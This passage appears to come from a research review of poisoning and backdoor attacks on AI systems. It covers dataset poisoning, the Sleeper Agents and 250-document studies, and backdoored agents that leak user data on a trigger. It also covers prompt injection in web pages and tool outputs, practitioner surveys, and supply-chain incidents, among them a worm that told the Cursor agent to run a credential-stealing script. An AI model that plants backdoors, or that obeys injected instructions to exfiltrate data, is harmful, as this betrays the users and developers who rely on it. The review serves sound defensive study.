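To see what such an attacker could achieve, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images with suitable captions, hosted on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy put a chosen image in the wrong category 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a harmless image as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

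The other weakness was in Wikipedia, which many language models are trained on. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers use periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was taken. The timing of the snapshots was predictable, so an attacker could make edits just before a page was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could get into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. They doubted that anyone would reach this figure in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive IP addresses. The median estimate for 35 other languages was higher, at 8.2 per cent. The researchers based these estimates on past records and made no edits themselves.

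They also looked for signs that someone had already used the first method. In one collection they found a single domain that matched the pattern, and its new owner was only using it to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, and knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this kind.

The maintainers of six collections responded by publishing hashes of the images, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Downloaders who do this also lose usable images, because websites often resize or re-encode them for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes in 2023. Hashes are also little help with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models, because nobody has a trusted original to compare it with.

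### Safety training and sleeper agents

Language models go through further training after they have learned from web text, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. This might have removed backdoors as a side effect. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models and then applied the standard methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the hidden behaviour could survive all three:

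- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's ratings of its answers
- adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them in that way

In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. A developer could then have mistaken a compromised model for a safe one.

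The experiment tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor. It did not measure how likely anyone is to plant one, or test whether an outsider could do so by putting text on the web.

### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers generally described the amount of poison in pre-training data, the huge body of text from which a language model first learns, as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. This made large models look safer, since they learn from more text and an attacker would have to supply proportionately more poison. In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether larger models do require proportionately more poison, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant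 Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each learned from about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

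The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-parameter model.

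The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The smallest model learned from 600 million × 20 = 12 billion tokens, and the poisoned share was

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035 per cent

For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, the share was 0.00016 per cent, or about one token in 620,000. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed if success had depended on controlling 0.1 per cent of the data.

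| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents (%) | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 | 155,000 |

One person could write 250 documents, but getting 155,000 into a training set is a large operation. A bigger training set also draws on more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues therefore concluded that poisoning gets easier as models grow. They suggested that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

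They also tested the result by teaching an open model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its training, to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The poisoned share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Answering harmful requests is more dangerous than producing gibberish, but planting that behaviour required access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder for an outsider to reach than the public web.

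The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages its work only in certain situations, might need more examples. It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the rest of a real developer's process. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they hadn't planted theirs in pre-training. Souly and colleagues said they had not demonstrated an attack that worked from beginning to end.

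### From a web comment to a training set

A further gap in the 250-document study was that the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish it and hope that it got through the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

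P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software converted the pages to plain text. Filters from Dolma 3, a public training set, let through 5.5 per cent of the poisoned pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

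At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. However, the figure of 250 does not apply directly to these comments, which averaged fewer than 40 words. The documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would be a far smaller dose.

Graf and colleagues also measured the effect of such comments on models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. The comments praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They contained no trigger, so this was a general bias, the mildest grade of subversion. The largest model preferred the praised company 52.5 per cent of the time without poison, 63.7 per cent when the comments made up 0.001 per cent of its training tokens, and 71.5 per cent when they made up 0.1 per cent. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean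 conversations, its poisoned versions preferred that company only 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the clean version did. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect of the largest dose.

Even the smallest dose for the 1.3-billion-weight model, about 520,000 tokens, would take some 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. With a 0.13 per cent chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages, of which about 260,000 would have a comment section. A well-organised propaganda campaign could do this, but in this experiment the comments would have had very little influence on the finished model.

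Text in automated advertisements never reached the training data, because the usual crawlers save a page before its advertisements load. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the false claims but removed the poison from gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study. The researchers posted nothing on real websites and tested only one set of filters, so a company with different filters could see a higher or lower rate.

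### Agents that learn from recorded work

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating a browser or calling other software. To train an agent cheaply, they record what a stronger model sees and does at each step of many tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model on these records, called traces. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, examined three points at which an attacker could interfere: the traces, the base model, and the websites and tools that the stronger model uses while producing the traces. In each case, the attacker wanted the agent to send the user's private data to an outside server when it met the trigger.

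They used two standard tests of agents, one with customer-service tools and one with websites. In the customer-service test, they added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones. Forty poisoned traces had no effect and 80 worked about 1 per cent of the time, but 100 worked 97 per cent of the time. In the web test, which used 45,000 clean examples, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 worked 99 per cent of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones, so a developer who watched only task performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

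Later clean training did not remove the backdoors. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, agents built on a backdoored base model still leaked data more than 90 per cent of the time in the customer-service test and every time in the web test. However, a quarter to a half of the base models' earlier training examples had been poisoned. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to a more lightly poisoned agent, rewarding it for each completed task. Its task success rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack success rate stayed above 99 per cent. The reward did not discourage leaks, because the agent could leak data and still complete the task.

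In the third route, which was new, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output and never touches the training data. The stronger model follows the instructions while recording traces, and the smaller model learns from those traces to do the same. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time when poisoned traces made up 5 per cent of the customer-service data, and 92 per cent of the time when they made up 2.3 per cent of the web data. Some of these attacks would have worked anyway, because agents that had not learned from poisoned traces followed the same instructions 17 per cent of the time in customer service and 41 per cent on the web.

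Boisvert and colleagues then screened the traces with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to spot harmful content. When the poison had come in through web pages, the best guardrail caught 69 per cent of it with no false alarms. More than 370 poisoned examples remained, and 225 had been enough for some effect. The same guardrail caught only 3 per cent of the poison that the researchers had inserted directly into the web traces. Sending data to a server is normal for an agent, and it looks wrong only to someone who knows what the user asked for. Another tool, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights, flagged every malicious task but also at least 97 per cent of harmless ones.

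All of this took place in simulated shops and websites. The models had at most 32 billion weights, and the poisoned web agents were not very capable, completing only about one task in six when the poison came through web pages. The attack worked best when it didn't interfere with the task. When it was meant to send the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the agent completed only 5 per cent of its tasks, which any developer would notice.

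## Why did practitioners discount the warnings?

In 2017 Gu and colleagues urged practitioners to be more careful with other people's models. Studies of practitioners from 2020 onwards suggest that few companies were doing much about attacks on their models. Many model builders had never heard of such attacks. Those who had usually thought other dangers were more urgent, and some of their reasons were good.

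### Interviews at 28 organisations

The first study of this kind, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), came from Microsoft and reported on interviews at 28 organisations. Its title is the research field's name for all attacks on machine learning systems, including backdoors. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking. At each one, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. At some organisations, one person held both roles.

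"Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives" (2020) draws on interviews with 28 organisations, all of which said the security of AI systems was important to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main threat was targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

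The researchers then went through a list of 11 attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most.

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whether a given record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a finished model) | 2 |
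| Attacking the machine learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |
| Three other attacks | 0 |

Siva Kumar and colleagues gave BadNets as their example of both a backdoored model, which got four votes, and a supply-chain attack, which got none. Each organisation could choose only one attack, so the zero means that the supply chain was no organisation's main worry, though some may have thought about it.

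The researchers suspected that many people who voted for poisoning had Tay in mind, so the ten votes may not show concern about model subversion. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and the company suspended it in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. A financial technology company told the researchers that it feared its own system might make inappropriate recommendations in the same way. Unlike this kind of poisoning, which is embarrassing because everyone can see it, a backdoor is dangerous because it is hidden.

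Some of the paper's totals don't agree. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems, but in the findings the figure is 22 of 25, because three government bodies had not given a satisfactory answer. The larger figure may count those three as lacking tools. The votes in the table and the breakdown of organisations by type both add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations with one vote each, so the researchers may have counted one of them twice. These discrepancies don't change the broad result, but the sample was small and left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe.

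### Few attacks on record

Companies tend to prepare for attacks that have already happened to them or to others like them, and hardly any practitioners could name an attack on a model. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, in at least 26 countries. Twenty-four of them reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on a model. Nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security incidents such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

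Even the five cases were doubtful, and nobody described a planted backdoor. Three involved inputs that had fooled a finished model, and in two of those, both about self-driving vehicles, the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two were cases of poisoning. One respondent gave almost no detail, and the other said that a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

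About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems was unlikely or very unlikely in the next 12 months, and 17 per cent thought it was likely or very likely. Organisations that had already suffered an incident, or expected one, had more protective measures in place. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with companies waiting for an attack before spending money on defence.

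The lack of incidents would be better evidence of safety if companies had been looking for them. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, for an average of 80 minutes each. None reported monitoring their models for attacks, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Several tested their models by hand, and one promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke the model. Testing like this finds ordinary bugs but is unlikely to hit on a backdoor's trigger. A company with a backdoored model would probably see a few odd mistakes and attribute them to the model's normal error rate.

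The thin record is therefore only weak evidence that attacks were rare, although Carlini and colleagues had looked for poisoned image collections and found nothing malicious. One of Mink's interviewees, who worked with classified data for a defence intelligence agency, claimed to see attacks on machine learning "all the time", but the secrecy of that work makes the claim hard to check.

Exaggerated forecasts probably hurt the researchers' case. In 2020 the market research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Later surveys found nothing close to that share.

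### Could an attacker reach the training data?

Grosse and colleagues also gave their 139 respondents a two-sentence description of each attack, without its name, and asked whether it was relevant to them and why. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. In nine replies, the reason was the particular use of the model. For example, one respondent's data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. In another eight, the reason was doubt that anyone would be motivated to try.

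The same group then tested whether academic papers had overestimated attackers. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), they surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Just over half already had models in production. They compared the answers with the threat models in published research, which state what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

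The answers about training data supported the sceptics. Of the 271 respondents, 71.6 per cent said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6 per cent said that outsiders could. To use a backdoor planted by poisoning that data, an attacker must usually also send the finished model an input containing the trigger. Only 4.7 per cent of respondents let outsiders both access the training data and send inputs to the model. Academic papers assumed that attackers had far more access. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. At most about one respondent in nine took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

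This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but locking up the finished dataset doesn't protect the sources it came from. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 42 per cent had taken at least some of it from public sources, and 10 per cent had taken more than three-quarters of it from them.

Attackers often don't need to poison a large share of the training data. A tiny share was enough for Chen and colleagues' face-recognition backdoor, and later for the 250-document attack on language models. Papers that assumed 10 to 30 per cent may have made the attack look less practical than it was.

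The strongest reply is that victims' control over their own data does not stop an attacker from backdooring a model they download. Whoever publishes a model chooses its training data, runs the training and can alter the weights afterwards. As Grosse and colleagues point out, an attacker who backdoors a model that others will reuse does not need to touch their data. Of their respondents, 48.1 per cent took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, and only 24.3 per cent said that they used no third-party models. Gu and colleagues had warned about this situation, and Kurita and colleagues had since shown that some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

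The attacker still has to persuade people to download the model, and the backdoor has to survive any changes they make to it. But the objection that outsiders can't reach the training data doesn't apply. It is hard to know how many practitioners saw this, because the researchers who ran the 2022 survey asked about backdoors but left the respondents' explanations out of their analysis, since they resembled the ones for poisoning. The published reasons therefore all concern an attacker who tampers with data rather than one who supplies the model.

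### Cheaper attacks

A more practical objection was that criminals had easier ways to get what they wanted. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and industry researchers at companies such as Meta and Norton, made this case in detail. The title refers to a common academic method in which the attacker uses calculus to find the small changes to an input that will best fool a model.

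To find out what attackers really did, researchers studied a commercial system that detects phishing websites from their appearance. In July 2022 the system couldn't confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the model. Attackers had used crude methods: they had blurred or cropped a company's logo, changed the style of its name, or misspelt a word such as "password". Phishers had used similar tricks for decades, and they still worked. The researchers couldn't rule out more mathematical methods, but saw no reason why anyone would have bothered with them.

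They found the same attitude among defenders. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, had asked on Twitter why his field should give priority to adversarial examples when so many of the more common attacks already got past detection. He added that building a tool that produced varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark took a criminal much more resources than the calculation that academic papers concentrated on.

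Apruzzese and colleagues thought that researchers had paid too little attention to economic costs. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27 per cent didn't mention economics at all, and only 20 per cent included experiments on real systems.

Papers that did measure an attacker's effort often counted the queries sent to a model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but it consisted of two specialists and submitted its last entry on day 42. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries, but worked alone and finished in 12 days. A real criminal would probably have preferred the third-placed entrant's approach.

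All of these examples concern evasion, in which the attacker fools a model that somebody else trained honestly. A phisher has to do some work for every page, whereas someone who publishes a backdoored model does the work once, and each download adds a possible victim. Liu, Ma and colleagues had corrupted published models on a laptop, in most cases within hours.

Planting a backdoor in a model is a much less reliable way to profit than stealing a password. The attacker can't choose who downloads the model and may never find out who did. They still have to get the trigger into the model's input, and the model has to control something valuable. In 2020 a criminal who wanted money quickly had little reason to plant backdoors in models, and a company that spent its security budget on preventing phishing was probably right to do so. This reasoning applies less to a patient attacker with a particular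 target, such as an intelligence service.

### Somebody else's job

Even people who accepted the danger was real often assumed somebody else was dealing with it. Many of the security analysts Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected the algorithms in popular machine learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against these attacks already. They were used to ordinary software, where large companies test libraries before release. Ten of the 28 organisations in the study bought machine learning as a service from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

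This is reasonable for a bought service, because the provider trained the model, is the only one who can inspect the training process and has a reputation to lose. It makes less sense for a model a stranger uploaded. The company behind the library has tested its own code but knows nothing about the weights people load with it, and the customer may have no vendor to hold responsible.

Responsibility was just as unclear inside companies. Mink and colleagues found that data scientists tended to pass it to the security team, the IT department or web developers, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. An engineer who worked on logistics said, "It's not my problem, actually." The security team might never look at a model. A data scientist at a bank described the security team there as relatively isolated and could not remember ever working with it on a project.

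This separation helps an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data. The attacker tampers with the data while one team is collecting it. A second team then trains the model on it, and the harm appears only after a third team has put the model into use. Several of Mink's interviewees didn't know how their data had been collected or what checks anyone had made. Some considered it safe only because it came from a client or inside the company.

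Practitioners had little reason at work to learn about adversarial machine learning. Nearly half of those interviewed had never heard of it, and only one could remember an assignment that took it into account. Compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. Deadlines were short. One interviewee estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and another interviewee thought a bank would refuse to accept that because accuracy was worth money.

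Worried companies also had few defences to buy. None of the 21 knew of a ready-made one, although several would have been happy to import one from a library they already used. Research prototypes weren't ready for use either, as the false alarms in Schuster and colleagues' tests had shown. A manager who read the warnings in 2020 and did nothing may have understood them but had no practical way to act on them.

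Others thought they were already protected. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), many practitioners accepted that ordinary security threats were real but questioned what anyone would gain by attacking a model. Nine believed that techniques they already used would work as defences. One interviewee had seen common criminals commit fraud by exploiting gaps in an AI system, though the criminals probably did not know that researchers had a name for this.

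If the separation between teams was part of the problem, people with a security background should have worried more than people who only built models, and there is some evidence that they did. In the 2022 survey, the 15 respondents from IT security companies rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than the other respondents did. Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning were also more concerned about individual attacks and had more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm the earlier finding that practitioners saw such attacks as futuristic, and suggested that the two or three years between the studies might explain the difference.

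In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a ten-minute online survey of only 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security, whether education or work experience (p = 0.017 and 0.035), but not with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists. The researchers made six such comparisons, so the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and neither security result meets that threshold. They also report the privacy results inconsistently, linking concern to work experience in privacy in the table but to education in privacy in the text.

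The academic half of the study was 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly specialists in information security. They tried two hacking puzzles about chatbots that learn from their users, one of which required them to poison the chatbot's training data. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from earlier puzzles of this type, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them. After trying the new puzzles, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security were unrelated. The students were volunteers who already liked security, so the result is weak evidence of how to reach the data scientists in Mink's interviews.

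### Some people listened early

The warnings did reach some practitioners. In October 2020, Kudelski Security's *Building A Simple Neural Network Backdoor* explained the problem to software developers and showed how little work an attack took. Its example adapted a pre-trained network to tell cats from dogs, using a public collection of 25,000 pictures, half of each animal. When 100 cat pictures were marked with a logo and labelled as dogs, making up less than 1 per cent of that class, the network mistook 40 of 50 new marked cats for dogs. With 500 marked pictures it mistook 49, and with 2,000 it mistook all 50. At 2,000, accuracy on ordinary pictures was about one percentage point lower, which may have been chance.

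This was a demonstration for beginners, with only two classes and a large, undisguised logo in the middle of each picture. But the post warned that developers who start from someone else's model may be passing on a backdoor without knowing it, a practical point that many of the surveyed companies had missed. It also warned that backdoored models might already be in use, or soon would be, but gave no evidence of one.

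Kudelski Security judged it unrealistic at the time to check a model for backdoors, and advised developers to consider what the model was for. A backdoor hardly matters in a pet classifier, but it does in a system that decides who may enter a building. For sensitive uses, Kudelski recommended training a model from scratch if a company had the data and money, and otherwise using models from trusted sources.

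Lohn (2021) also warned the US government about shared datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries in *Poison in the Well*, a policy report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His examples included BadNets, the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues, and Kurita's poisoned language models. He observed that people who designed or bought AI systems rarely considered attacks on the supply chain. He thought this was because they understood the risks poorly and found them hard to detect, not because attackers were holding back.

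Lohn's main evidence came from ordinary software. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers had tampered with one company's product and gained access to many American companies and government agencies that used it. Chinese hackers had also repeatedly attacked software at its source. Lohn reasoned that the Russian and Chinese governments would have an interest in corrupting AI systems as these became more valuable. This answers the objection about cheaper attacks, at least for states, which can wait years for a result. He was arguing by analogy, though, and had no example of a state poisoning a model. He acknowledged that nobody could say exactly how serious the risk was.

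He also gave reasons to doubt practitioners' confidence in their libraries. Machine learning libraries generally didn't check the hashes of the models and datasets they downloaded, although this was standard practice elsewhere in software. Libraries that did check hashes often used MD5, which had been broken for 15 years. An attacker can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash, then replace the harmless file with the malicious one.

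Lohn recommended that government agencies list the models, datasets and libraries their critical systems relied on, keep known-good copies in a trusted repository, and set up teams to attack their own AI systems. American defence and intelligence agencies had helped to fund the research behind BadNets well before this. One of them, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, was running TrojAI, a competition to detect tampering in pre-trained models. It was the only competition of its kind that Lohn could find, and so far it covered only the simplest image models.

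## Which real attacks made AI components an everyday security problem?

In 2021 Lohn had to use attacks on ordinary software as evidence. By the end of 2026 there had been many attacks on AI components, but few resembled the ones academics had studied. Most used ordinary malware to steal passwords or computing power, and reached AI developers through the packages, model files and tools they install every day.

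### Software packages

The SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through a trusted supplier, and so did whoever planted the 2024 back door in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Anyone who installs such software trusts everybody who can change it, and AI libraries depend on many packages that other people maintain.

In 2022, the nightly version of the machine learning library PyTorch, which is built every day, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch's developers kept in their own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and the standard installer gave priority to the public copy. According to PyTorch, people who installed the nightly version with that installer on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It could copy login keys, environment variables (settings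 that often include passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and send them to an outside server.

The stable version of PyTorch did not use the package. In the nightly version, the malicious program ran only if a user's code called the component the package supplied. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, records that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Outsiders could not confirm this, so it was safest for anyone who had run the program to replace their keys.

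The next attack was plainly meant to make money. Ultralytics is a library for recognising objects in images, and Schneier (2024), in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, puts its downloads at almost 60 million. On 4 December 2024 an attacker put a cryptocurrency-mining program into an official release. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the attack to the automated process that built Ultralytics's releases on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A flaw in that process, which someone had already reported, let an outsider run commands by proposing a change to the project.

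The developers' first attempt at a clean release also contained the miner. On 7 December the attacker used a stolen publishing key to upload two more malicious versions directly to PyPI. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives times for three of the four versions, which were available for about 21 hours in total. According to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, the first alert came from ComfyUI, an image-generation program with an add-on that used the library. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, considered whether a malicious model had played a part. The miner was in the library itself, so the attack didn't need a malicious model.

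LiteLLM lets a program send requests to different companies' language models through one interface, so a machine that runs it may hold access keys for several of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) attributes them to a group called TeamPCP. The malicious code searched for login keys, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, tried to spread to other servers, and left behind a program that the attackers could use to install more malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the probable origin of the attack as Trivy, a security scanner that the developers ran automatically on their own code.

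PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes. Paganini reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, or roughly 85,000 times in an average 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably much lower, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions, and automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it specifies the exact version of each package and so didn't install the new ones.

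In June 2026, a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) called Miasma made AI coding tools part of the attack. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes it to TeamPCP too, but also describes it as a variant of an earlier worm. A toolkit version of that earlier worm had become public in May, so other people could have used the code.

Miasma first spread through packages, including 32 from the software company Red Hat. The attackers had taken over Red Hat's publishing process, so the malicious versions carried genuine signatures. The worm then began adding files to source-code repositories. The files took effect when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool, such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, or in the editor VS Code. These tools read settings from the project folder, and some settings start a program automatically. For Cursor, the attackers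 wrote an instruction telling the AI agent to run a setup script, and relied on the agent to follow it. The script stole credentials, which the worm used to add itself to more repositories.

On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reported that the worm had compromised all 73. Microsoft told the same outlet only that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content, and had since restored them all. NSFOCUS describes in detail a malicious change to only one, durabletask. The count of 73 is therefore reliable for disabled repositories, but not necessarily for infected ones. While the repositories were offline, teams that relied on them to build their software could not do so.

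The attackers apparently got in with credentials they had obtained by 19 May, when they tampered with the durabletask package on PyPI. Either nobody had replaced those credentials in the 17 days since, or the worm had stolen the new ones. By the time NSFOCUS analysed it, Miasma had affected more than 473 packages and similar items at over 100 organisations.

### Malicious code in model files

For several years, people had been uploading model files that contained hidden programs. The security company JFrog had been scanning new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day, and in 2024 its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models there with harmful code, most of them in PyTorch's pickle-based format. One model opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. This kind of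 back door gives access to the computer and has nothing to do with the model's answers.

It is less clear how many of the 100 were real attacks. JFrog says it counted only models with "real, harmful payloads", but it also says that most supposedly malicious payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to get code to run. According to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog's researchers said in an email that ten were "truly malicious".

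It was unclear whether even the reverse shell was a real attack. It connected to an address on a South Korean research network, and a very similar model carried a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine containing fake secrets to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived and the connection ended after a day. Other users had reported a related model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

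*Models Are Codes* gives a better idea of the scale. It introduces a detector called MalHug, which ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used a feature of Keras that can run code. It also found nine malicious loading scripts, small programs that run when someone opens a dataset, among 176,000 datasets. One script stole passwords and cookies saved in the Chrome browser.

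These totals also include proofs of concept, so the share of real attacks was lower. But the researchers may have missed some malicious models, because they could not access every model and their detector relied on a list of dangerous functions that may have been incomplete. The malicious uploads dated from March 2022 to June 2024, and a growing share came from the last six months. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found 400 models with malicious code among more than a million. If JFrog's total was below two million, its rate was at least one and a half times MalHug's, but the two groups may have counted different things.

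In January 2025 ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two more models that contained reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe because the files were damaged in a way it could not handle, although the malicious part still ran. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner. The uploaders had not imitated any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of a new method than an attempt to reach many victims.

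The fake OpenAI repository of spring 2026 was a more serious attempt to attract victims. It used OpenAI's name to distribute a program that steals passwords and other personal data. The repository displayed 244,000 downloads and likes from 667 accounts. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer judged that most of those accounts were automatically generated, and suspected that someone had also inflated the download count. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the malware, but they made the repository more appealing to users who judge a model by its downloads.

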